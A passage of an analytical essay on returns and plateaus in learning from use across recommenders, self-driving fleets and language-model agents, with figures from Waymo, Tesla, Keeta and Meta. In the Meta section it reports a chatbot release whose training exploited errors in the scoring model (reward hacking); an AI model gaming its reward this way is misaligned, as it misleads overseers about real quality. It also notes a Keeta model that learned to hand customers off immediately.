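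Neither mattered as much as giving the model the right information, especially the user's past behaviour and the ad's past performance. Combining two types of model also improved predictions by more than 3%. Even in 2014, Facebook had more to gain from better design than from more of the same data.

ByteDance's *Monolith* (2022) tested much faster updates. It trained a model on the first five days of a seven-day public set of advertising records, then simulated live use on the last two. It measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above an unclicked one. Without updates, AUC was about 79.4%. Updating every five hours raised it to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78%, and every half hour to 79.80%. Updating more often also has diminishing returns, since five-hour updates already gave most of the gain.

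In a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18%, depending on the day. That is far more than in the simulation, but the results don't include the age of the comparison model's training data. The benefit also varied widely in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025), where models without updates had an AUC 0.19% to 2.24% lower than regularly updated ones across three datasets.

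ByteDance updates different parts of its model at different speeds. Most of the parameters describe particular users, videos or ads, and the system sends changes to these every minute. An update to 100,000 of them is about 400 megabytes, while the whole model is several terabytes. The parameters that all predictions share capture general patterns connecting these users and items. They change much more slowly, so the system copies them only once a day, when traffic is lowest. ByteDance noticed no clear loss from this delay.

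### More data in 2026

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, Abdou (2026) trained ten combinations of software and algorithm on samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions from 11 public datasets. The paper measured NDCG@10, which scores a list of ten recommendations. If a test user has one hidden item to find, the list scores 1 when that item is first, 0.5 when it is third and 0.29 when it is tenth. The largest sample gave the best result in about 75% of cases, and Abdou saw no general point at which more data stopped helping. The exceptions included the music dataset Last.fm, two shopping datasets and one algorithm.

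Abdou's summary chart rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1. This makes a rise from 0.200 to 0.201 look as steep as one from 0.1 to 0.2, so the chart shows that results were still improving but not by how much. He also passed only the sampled data to the evaluation software, so the test apparently changed along with the amount of training data.

In *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used records from the Chinese payment app Alipay. Their model turns each person's history into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier then uses for tasks such as choosing whom to show an advertisement. With 180 days of history per person, results improved as the number of people grew to about 30 million, then flattened. With 100 million people, results improved up to about 60 days of history per person, then flattened. A typical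 user produced about six events a day, so results flattened at roughly 32 billion events in the first case and 36 billion in the second.

Dou and colleagues attribute the plateau to repetition in the data. A commuter who pays the same fare every morning adds an event each day but very little information. They therefore compressed each history into a short series of codes, in which the first code captures the broad pattern and later ones capture what the first missed. Beyond about 12 million people or 64 days, models trained on the codes did better than models trained on raw histories. They also kept improving where the others had levelled off, so part of the plateau had come from the form of the data.

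Chen, Su and colleagues applied more than 40 changes to three types of recommender and trained the resulting models at several scales. A power law fitted nearly all of the models, whether the change helped or harmed them. In the variants they list, it explained over 97% of the variation in loss. The largest runs used about 4.2 billion advertising records.

Researchers can use these curves to predict the result of a full run from smaller ones. Five runs at 10% to 50% of full scale together use about 55% as much compute as one full run. A single small test can be misleading, because adding film genres to the data made a recommender based on Meta's Llama worse at small scale but better at full scale. The method also doesn't always work. With the same genre information, a very small Qwen model didn't follow a power law.

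### How the findings fit together

Google's advertising models have already trained on more data than any of these experiments used. *Data Efficiency for Large Recommendation Models* (Jain, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models learn from hundreds of billions of examples and that the benefits of simply scaling up "have begun to plateau".

| Study | What increased | Largest amount | Measure | Result |
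|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou | interactions | 100 million | NDCG@10 | no general plateau |
| Chen, Su and colleagues | usually data and model together | 4.2 billion records | mainly loss | power law |
| Dou and colleagues | people or days of history | 100 million people, 180 days | success at later tasks | flattens at 30 million people or 60 days |
| Jain and colleagues | historical advertising data | hundreds of billions of examples | loss | gains levelling off |

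Much of the difference is due to scale. Dou and colleagues saw flattening at more than 300 times as much data as Abdou's largest sample, so his curves could keep rising for a long way before reaching a similar point.

The studies also added different kinds of data. Abdou's sampling kept each person's share of the total the same, so someone with 200 film ratings would have only two in a 1% sample. A larger sample therefore mostly gave the model more ratings from the same people, and going from two ratings to 200 reveals a lot about a person's taste. Dou and colleagues instead added new people, each with half a year of history, to a model that had already learned from tens of millions of others.

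Chen, Su and colleagues usually enlarged the model along with the data, which delays the plateau that a model of fixed size would reach. Dou and colleagues kept the model at about 100 million weights while they varied the data. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, though. When they enlarged a bigger model from 200 million to 400 million weights, its training loss fell, but its accuracy on later tasks hardly changed. The extra weights had mainly learned repetitive details. An operator who watched only the loss would have concluded that the model was still getting more useful.

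A good fit to a power law also doesn't rule out a plateau at larger scales. Kuaishou's formula has a floor, but over any tenfold range its curve is nearly straight on logarithmic axes. Chen, Su and colleagues' experiments covered roughly a tenfold range of data.

Poor data can also hide a power law. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) argues that earlier studies of recommenders based on language models failed to find one because their interaction logs were flawed. Kuaishou's result suggests that real logs can be good enough to reveal one, at least once engineers have organised them and added written descriptions of the videos.

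### Keeping up after the curve flattens

Continued learning lets a model learn more about existing patterns and keep up as people, products and prices change. Abdou's experiment measured only the first benefit, because he removed the dates from his data.

Once a Google model has enough history, engineers can drop the oldest days of data as new ones arrive without making it less accurate, so more history would add little. But the model still trains on billions of new examples a day, because it would otherwise become outdated as users' behavior changes.

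To measure how quickly performance fades without retraining, Ploshkin and colleagues froze their model's weights but kept feeding it each user's latest behaviour. Over gaps of up to four days, its advantage over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. At that rate, the 0.81% improvement would disappear in about 16 days. They now retrain the model daily on the latest three days of results.

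A comparison over time can miss this benefit. If this month's model scores the same as last month's did, the loop may appear to have stopped working, even though the score would have fallen without it. The right comparison is between the updated model and a frozen copy of the older one on the same day's traffic.

Old data also has a limit that no amount of it can overcome. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, proved that when the world changes, even an unlimited supply of old data can be worth only a finite amount of fresh data. A simple example shows why. Suppose a model's error, above the floor, is 1/√*D* after training on *D* fresh examples. If the examples are old, the changes since then add 0.01. An old dataset of size *D* is then worth

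1 / (1/√*D* + 0.01)²

fresh examples.

| Old examples | Worth in fresh examples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 million | 8,300 |
| unlimited | 10,000 |

A small operator mainly lacks data, so old records help it almost as much as new ones, while a large operator gains almost nothing from additional old records and benefits most from the daily flow of new ones. A competitor with enough recent data can therefore catch up with a company that has collected records for a decade.

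How quickly data loses value depends on the subject. Valavi and colleagues trained a small language model on Reddit posts and found that 100 megabytes of text lost half its value in about seven years. In advertising, Ploshkin and colleagues could measure a decline within days.

### Which of an agent's skills go stale

For agents, these results raise the question of how quickly each kind of knowledge goes out of date. *TiC-LM* (2025) offers some evidence. It trained language models with 3 billion weights on web pages month by month, from May 2013 to July 2024, and compared each version with a model trained on the whole period. The figures below are gaps in prediction loss, so higher is worse.

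| Test material | Gap on material from the time of training | Gap on later material |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| Manuals for NumPy, a library from 1995 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.142 |
| Manuals for PyTorch, a library from 2016 | −0.002 | 0.175 |

The models were no worse at later mathematics than at mathematics from their own time, but they were much worse on later PyTorch material. Mixing equal amounts of data from every earlier month into each update improved results on mathematics and NumPy but worsened them on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, so the effect of old data varied even within programming.

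Stronger models have a similar weakness. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family on successive versions of popular Python libraries. Most models were less accurate on newer versions of functions that had changed, while their accuracy on stable functions stayed nearly the same. Telling the models which version to use didn't solve the problem. But the models had no tools in this test, and a deployed agent can often look up the current documentation.

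Planning and debugging probably age much more slowly. Reproducing an error, narrowing down its cause and testing the repair will still be sensible after the next PyTorch release, even if the commands change. Researchers have little direct evidence on this. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) used the task of finding the cheapest almonds and rice crackers in six versions of a simulated online shop. The code that read the pages and operated the buttons needed repairs in three versions. The written procedure (search each category, reject false matches and add up the lowest prices) reportedly needed none. This was a single case, reconstructed afterwards, and a person helped to adapt the code.

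A general procedure can still become wrong when the task changes. Cao also tested a discount that made a pair of more expensive products cheaper together, at $7 instead of $8. A small Qwen model chose the right pair even with the old procedure in its prompt, but the prompt also stated the discount. An agent that has to discover such a change might follow the old procedure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of stored agent skills, warns that these skills can fail as tools and data formats change, and finds that current systems rarely check for this before something breaks.

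| Agent's knowledge | Likely speed of ageing | Sensible way to refresh it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's prices, staff and approval rules | days to months | look up current records |
| Functions in a fast-changing software library | months | read the manual, and retrain occasionally |
| How to plan a task or find a bug | years | retrain when there is something new to learn |

The speeds in this table are estimates, but they suggest that agents, unlike recommenders, may get much of the benefit of freshness from text, without changing their weights. Ploshkin and colleagues' frozen recommender declined even though it received fresh histories, so new information in the input did not replace retraining. There is no written record of how millions of people's tastes changed last week, but software developers publish release notes and a company can record a new approval rule for an agent to read.

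Skills such as debugging change slowly, so a record of a well-solved bug may remain a useful example for years, although changes to the agent make it less suitable for some kinds of training. An agent company can therefore build up data that stays useful for longer than an advertising company's does. But once further examples stop improving the agent's debugging, the company has little reason to keep collecting them. It would get more from sessions that involve newly released tools, or from customers whose work the agent has not seen before.

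## Returns and plateaus in self-driving

A recommender company can detect a gain of a fraction of a percent in a week-long test. In driving, the events that matter most are too rare for such a short test to detect a similar gain. According to Waymo's safety page, human drivers in the areas where it operates have a crash that injures someone about once every 265,000 miles. A developer therefore has to collect many uneventful miles to find the few that its cars can learn from, and then many more to show that the cars have improved.

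### From the road to the next release

Tesla's supervised fleet drives about 38 million miles a day. At 30 miles an hour, that is more than a million hours of driving, far too much to upload and label in full. Developers therefore use triggers, conditions that mark a short clip for saving. Typical triggers are hard braking, a person taking over from the software, or a difference between what the driver did and what a new model, running in the background, would have done. A trigger that fired once every 1,000 miles would reduce the day's driving to 38,000 clips, or about 320 hours at 30 seconds each.

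Finding one particular kind of scene is harder. Suppose one clip in 100,000 shows a ladder lying in the road, and a detector catches 90% of ladders but also flags 0.1% of the other clips by mistake. In a million clips, it finds nine of the ten ladders but also flags about 1,000 clips without one. A person or a slower, more accurate model then has to sort them. Waymo uses its Critic for much of this searching so that its engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases.

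The next step is to label what each clip contains. This is easier than identifying objects from a moving car, because the clip also shows what happened next. A dark shape 100 metres ahead may be impossible to identify, but a few seconds later it is clearly a ladder, and software can copy that label back to the earlier frames. Engineers can then simulate variations, such as the same ladder at night or with a motorcycle alongside, and test the new model on them before release.

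Waymo's cars have a separate safety system that checks whether each path the driving model proposes stays within physical limits and traffic laws. It can block a path that risks a collision, so a mistake by the driving model doesn't necessarily cause a crash.

Further progress is expensive because of the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of cases. Suppose a developer needs 20 examples of each kind of scene:

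| Kinds of scene | Each occurs once every | Miles needed for 20 examples of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 miles | 2 million |
| 100 | 1 million miles | 20 million |
| 1,000 | 10 million miles | 200 million |

Each row of the table accounts for the same number of difficult encounters, one every 10,000 miles. Learning to handle the encounters in each successive row therefore prevents as many problems as the row before but takes ten times as many miles. Triggers reduce storage and labelling, but not the miles needed to encounter rare events such as a ladder falling off a truck.

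### Waymo's study of scale

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how Waymo's models improve with scale. The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of a scene to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. It worked like a language model, with small movements from a fixed list in place of tokens.

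The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, on seven computing budgets. Prediction loss fell roughly as a power law as the budget grew. For a budget *C*, the best number of weights *N* and of training examples *D* followed

*N* ∝ *C*^0.63 and *D* ∝ *C*^0.44

With ten times the computing, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The same formulas imply that a developer with ten times as many examples needs about 190 times as much computing to make the best use of them, and a model about 27 times as large. Given the uncertainty in the exponent for the number of examples, the computing needed could be anywhere from 100 to 430 times as much. A company can therefore make full use of a bigger fleet's data only if it also spends far more on training and can fit the larger model into a car.

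Baniodeh and colleagues also found signs of a plateau. The loss curve bent as it fell, and a power law with a floor fitted it much better than one without. The floor may partly reflect how unpredictable people are, but the researchers suspect the limited dataset, the heavy overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene, so better data might lower it. They cite an earlier study of 30,000 hours of driving that found large gains from including more rare scenes.

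Lower prediction loss doesn't guarantee better driving, because a car's small errors can lead it into situations its training data rarely covered. The team therefore tested the models in 30-second simulations, in which some road users reacted to the car and others replayed recorded movements. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the car followed one of them until the next set. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver.

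Failures fell as the training budget grew, so scale improved simulated driving as well as prediction. But two of the three kinds of failure measure how much the driving differs from human driving, and a safer driver might also differ. The range of budgets was also too narrow to establish how failures would fall at larger scales.

The cars can also learn from other people's driving. Models trained only on the other road users around Waymo's cars could predict the Waymo car's own movements, and ten miles of such observation were worth two to three miles of demonstration. But the study used only miles driven by people, so it doesn't measure the return to deploying the software.

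### Tesla's miles and Waymo's

Tesla's supervised fleet covers the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's study in under four hours. Tesla is not far ahead of Waymo despite this, so the quantity of driving alone does not determine progress in self-driving.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of miles | customers who supervise the car | driverless taxis |
| Supervised miles | over 10 billion by May 2026 | no comparable customer fleet |
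| Driverless miles | 1 million by September 2026; 10 million "autonomous" by December | 271.3 million by June 2026 |
| Sensors | cameras | cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers |
| Maps | mainly ordinary navigation maps | detailed maps made in advance |
| Driving software | one network from sensor data to steering | several large models and a separate safety check |
| Driverless service | robotaxis in a few cities | 13 to 15 areas |

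Tesla's newest taxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. It relies on cameras alone, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026). Kothari reports that the Cybercab runs in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on 10 December. Waymo has 13 operating areas according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), but 15 according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

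Tesla's customers had driven about 37 times as many supervised miles by May as Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June, yet Waymo runs a much larger driverless service. So the number of miles can't be the main reason for the difference. The companies also differ in sensors, maps, software and starting date, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most.

Supervised and driverless miles also provide different evidence. When a Tesla owner takes over, the recording shows that the owner was worried, but not whether the car would have crashed. A driverless mile shows the full consequences of the software's decisions. Billions of supervised miles are therefore very useful for finding rare scenes, but much less useful for showing that the car can drive safely without supervision.

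Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reports that Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". Waymo competes with Tesla, so its view is not neutral. Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, considers Tesla's strategy more scalable and attributes Waymo's early start partly to the many sensors it could fit to each car. Tesla's unsupervised mileage is also growing quickly from a small base. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) covers the total Tesla announced in July 2026, and Dow reported 1 million miles six weeks later. If cars with only cameras match Waymo's safety record over hundreds of millions of miles, Tesla's large fleet will look like a better investment than it does now.

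### The cost of proving reliability

Driverless miles matter so much partly because reliability is expensive to prove. Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its trials, independently each time. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, then *n* successes in a row are good evidence that the true failure rate is below *p*. Solving for *n* gives

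*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

since ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| Success rate to prove | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | under an hour |
| 99% | 299 | 7 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | a month |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | ten months |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes ten times as much evidence to demonstrate. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million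 miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

That is the best case, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough for 96 deaths. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's lowest figure.

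Injuries are much more common, so a developer needs fewer miles to prove something about them. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Tesla's 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" were too few. Human drivers in Waymo's areas would average 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have none about a quarter of the time.

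Strictly, such a proof covers only the version of the software that drove the miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take well over a year to drive 275 million. It can't leave its software unchanged for that long, so it has to rely on tests and simulation to show that each new version is no worse than the last. The need to prove safety is one reason for the slow learning loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in driving.

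### How the march of nines can be constant

Karpathy's march of nines, in which each nine takes the same amount of work, is compatible with this arithmetic because it describes the work of building a reliable system, not of proving that the system is reliable. An engineer might fix the main cause of a fault in a week and then need ten months of trials to confirm the improvement.

Engineers also need evidence to build the system, because they have to find failures before they can fix them. A system that succeeds 99% of the time produces 100 failures in 10,000 trials, while one that succeeds 99.99% of the time needs a million trials to produce as many. If engineers learn mainly from failures, each additional nine of reliability can take the same amount of work only if the supply of trials, real or simulated, grows about tenfold each time.

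Waymo's supply of driving data did grow on roughly that scale. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, a 280-fold increase. If an operator's annual mileage stopped growing, each additional nine of reliability would take longer than the last. It would take longer still if failures followed a power law with a low exponent. For example, if the failure rate fell with the square root of the data, each nine would take 100 times as much data as the one before.

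### The exchange between Karpathy and Patel

In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he and Karpathy discussed whether progress on agents will be as slow as it has been in self-driving.

**The consequences of failure.** Karpathy compared self-driving with serious software, where one security hole can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which people casually generate low-stakes programs. Patel responded that people usually treat the severity of mistakes as a reason for slow progress that is particular to self-driving. He suggested that a person makes a mistake on the road every 400,000 miles or seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without one. (A typical American would take closer to 30 years to drive that far.) He then strengthened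 Karpathy's case by noting that an agent writes code constantly, so it would produce seven years' worth of human output much sooner.

Karpathy's comparison of software to driving is right about the possible damage, but it leaves out the chance to catch a mistake before it does harm. A team can test and review code for days before anyone uses it, whereas a car has to act within a fraction of a second. Software therefore resembles driving most closely where agents can change a live system without review.

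Patel argued that if language models already supply the perception and common sense that self-driving developers had to build, taking an agent into a new field should be like taking today's self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that language models bring more general intelligence but doubted that they generalise that well without further work.

Waymo's expansion partly supports Patel's argument. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and by November 2026 it operated in at least 13 areas. Once the cars could drive well in a few cities, each new city evidently took much less time. But the task was the same in every city. An agent that moves from programming to contract law faces a larger change, because the task itself is different.

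Patel pointed out that models cost little to copy, and that a car needs a small model that responds quickly, while an agent can usually use a large one. Karpathy largely accepted both points and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. His remaining doubts were about what surrounds the technology, including law, insurance and public reaction. People have disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he expected something similar to happen to agents.

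Karpathy also argued that self-driving was still far from finished. He suspected that remote staff helped driverless cars more than passengers realised, although he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. An agent company could also appear to have automated a job while its employees handled the difficult cases.

Running many copies of an agent also makes its reliability easier to demonstrate, which neither of them discussed. A thousand copies of a coding agent could attempt 300,000 test problems in a few days, enough to demonstrate 99.999% reliability on problems of that kind if a program can mark the answers. If experts have to mark them at 25 minutes each, the marking takes 125,000 hours. So Patel's point about copies applies fully only where checking the answers also takes little work.

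### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's safety page compares its driverless miles through June 2026 with human driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The figure for human injuries includes an adjustment for crashes that people don't report. In a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Counting only the crashes that met this standard, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than people did. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. Better software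 can do less to prevent crashes of the second kind.

Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than human drivers in one city, Austin. That result is probably based on few miles, since Waymo was new there. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its 21 million miles in Austin.

Figures on the safety page also suggest that Waymo's driving became safer over time. One statistical example uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current figures imply about 80 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, so about 46 happened in the 200 million miles in between, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved, more than chance would easily explain, while the human rate used for comparison barely changed. This drop is hard to reconcile with a plateau.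 But Waymo also changed its software and mix of cities in that time, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from learning from the extra miles.

In Karpathy's terms, halving the rate is about a third of a nine, and Waymo's 82% advantage over human drivers is about three-quarters of one. Both are large safety gains, but they sound small in nines because people already drive more than 99.999% of their miles without an injury crash.

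Waymo's record on freeways is much less reassuring. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. Potter reports that the department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that a widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, the second such halt that year. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) reports that the ban followed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June.

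The crash statistics could not have revealed this problem, because the human figures exclude freeways and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. Waymo's recordings did include such scenes, since the 2025 scaling study's data covered both freeways and construction zones. A system can keep improving on average while remaining unreliable in one uncommon setting, and a regulator may judge it by that setting.

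### Which agents need many nines

How many nines an agent needs depends mainly on the cost of mistakes that nobody catches in time. If a success is worth *B* and a failure costs *L*, using the agent pays as long as

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > 0, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

The amounts below are only illustrative, but they show how widely the requirement varies.

| Agent's task | Value of a success | Cost of a failure | Highest tolerable failure rate | Trials to prove it |
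|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email that the user checks | $5 | $2 | 71% | 3 |
| Book a trip without confirmation | $20 | $500 | 4% | 77 |
| Pay an invoice without review | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Change a live database without a backup | $50 | $5 million | 0.001% | 300,000 |

The march of nines applies to agents that make payments, give medical instructions or run live systems without supervision. Operators of these agents should expect slow progress, as in driving, especially because small risks add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes only about 90% of 100-step tasks without an error. The march of nines hardly applies to email drafts, research summaries or prototype software that a person checks before relying on it.

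Operators of agents can often reduce the number of nines of reliability they need, which is much harder for a car company. If a backup limits the loss from a bad database change to $5,000, the tolerable failure rate rises from 0.001% to 1%, and showing that an agent meets it takes about 300 trials instead of 300,000. A reviewer who catches nine in ten mistakes reduces the reliability the agent needs by one nine.

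An operator that later wants to remove the reviewer faces the same difficulty as Tesla. Thousands of successful tasks under supervision don't show how the agent would do alone, because the reviewer may have corrected its worst mistakes. To find out, the operator has to record what the agent proposed before anyone changed it.

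## Returns so far and forecasts for language-model agents

Operators of recommenders and self-driving cars have many years of results to compare. For language-model agents that learn from use, companies have mostly published comparisons of a single update with the previous version, as Cursor did in its announcements. One comparison can show that an update helped, but only results from several rounds of updates can show whether the gains continue, shrink or stop.

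### A single step at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's internal assistant also provides evidence from only one round of improvement. According to *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, engineers traced 26 of 495 complaints from the assistant's users (5.25%) to the router and about 3.2% to the component that rewords a question before searching for documents. The other 91.5% had different causes, which this round didn't address.

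| Router | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model, 70 billion weights | 96% | 0.26 seconds |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, no extra training | 14% | 0.08 seconds |
| The same small model after fine-tuning | 96% | 0.08 seconds |

The new router is no more accurate than the old one. The team trained and tested it on 685 examples, at most 32 of which were corrected routing mistakes. The small model therefore seems to have learned mainly to copy what the large one already did well.

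The rewording component's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, and its delay fell by 40%. To train it, the engineers expanded four real mistakes into 5,000 synthetic examples and kept 500 of these for testing. With so few test examples, the 3.7-percentage-point gain has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points, so chance could explain it. NVIDIA didn't report whether complaints fell afterwards.

### Five rounds at Keeta

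The clearest curve so far for an agent that carries out tasks comes from Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Its customer-service agent deals with missing items, refunds and late deliveries in seven regions. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how Keeta set out to replace GPT-5.4 in this role with a model of its own that has 31 billion weights. The team first trained the model to imitate records of the existing service, then repeated this loop five times:

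1. The new model serves some customers while GPT-5.4 serves the rest.
2. An outside frontier model looks for mistakes in the new model's conversations and works out whether the model, a tool or the written instructions caused them.
3. For each mistake by the model, the outside model finds the first wrong decision and writes a better one.
4. Training moves the model toward the choices it makes when it can read the diagnosis and the correction, much as Cursor does with its hints to Composer.
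5. The new version takes a simulated test, and a person decides whether to release it.

Every version was tested on the same 559 simulated cases. The mistake rate below is the share of cases in which a later inspection confirmed an error. The last column compares real customers' ratings over the same period.

| Version | In service from | Cases passed | Mistake rate | Satisfied customers, compared with GPT-5.4 |
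|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 July 2026 | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| Round 1 | 11 August | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| Round 2 | 18 August | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| Round 3 | 27 August | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| Round 4 | 10 September | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| Round 5 | 5 October | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | | 96.8% | 4.60% | |

The first round removed about a third of the mistakes, the next three changed little, and the fifth cut the mistake rate by half. After round 4, an operator looking only at mistakes could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled, even though customers' ratings had improved during rounds 2 to 4.

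The last drop is also less reliable than it looks, because it amounts to about 12 conversations. The team chose the fifth version from several training configurations because it did best overall, so some of the improvement may come from a better method or a lucky selection. The final lead in satisfaction could easily be due to chance too. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that their model has caught up with GPT-5.4 on this measure. Its clearest advantage is price, since fully replacing GPT-5.4 with it lowers the cost per service order by 70.5%.

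Keeta's results show what learning from use can achieve when an operator pays for careful inspection. The outside model judges the work, so Keeta's model doesn't rely on customers' thanks or on its own judgement. Judging their own work made Kongsilp's simulated shopping agents perform worse. The training method also mattered. Keeta's model collapsed when the team trained it on the corrections by ordinary imitation. Preference optimisation, another common method, taught it to hand customers to human staff immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

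### Eight releases at Meta

Meta has published a longer series, for chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, it released eight versions in nine months, training each partly on conversations with earlier ones. It tested each release for a week against the version then in use (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). Seven of the eight increased both the share of people who engaged with the chatbots and how much those people used them.

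The gains didn't fade over the eight releases. The fourth raised the first measure by 4.5% and the second by 18.2%, and the seventh raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The fifth, however, left the first measure almost unchanged and lowered the second by 2.9%. Meta's scoring model had rated its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Training had produced replies that scored well because of errors in the scoring model. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three releases all improved engagement.

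This is good evidence that learning from use can keep producing gains for many rounds, but these chatbots were trained for engagement, so in that respect they resemble a recommender more than an agent that books flights. The training also made the model worse at mathematics. By launch, it scored 50.5% on a set of hard problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta had started with.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tested several ways of learning from simulated users' feedback over two rounds. Every method improved the model in both rounds, but two rounds are too few to show whether returns diminish.

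### Sequences of tasks with fixed weights

Researchers have tested longer task sequences with agents whose weights stay fixed and which carry over only notes, files or the record of earlier work. The results depend heavily on how the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences in which later tasks could reuse solutions or evidence from earlier ones with sequences that did not guarantee this. Memory systems differed clearly on the first kind. On the second kind, and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. An operator's real stream of tasks probably includes both kinds.

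Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much of the possible improvement agents achieve:

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier tasks in view, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement from experience across six kinds of work, including forecasting demand and querying an unfamiliar database. For comparison, an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has achieved 25%. The same model achieved 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. A more elaborate memory system achieved 8.6% and cost more than any other system tested. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback had contradicted them.

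Experience may save time without improving the result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. They compared agents that kept their earlier work with copies that started afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents led by 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. An operator that pays for every minute of computing would still value the time saved.

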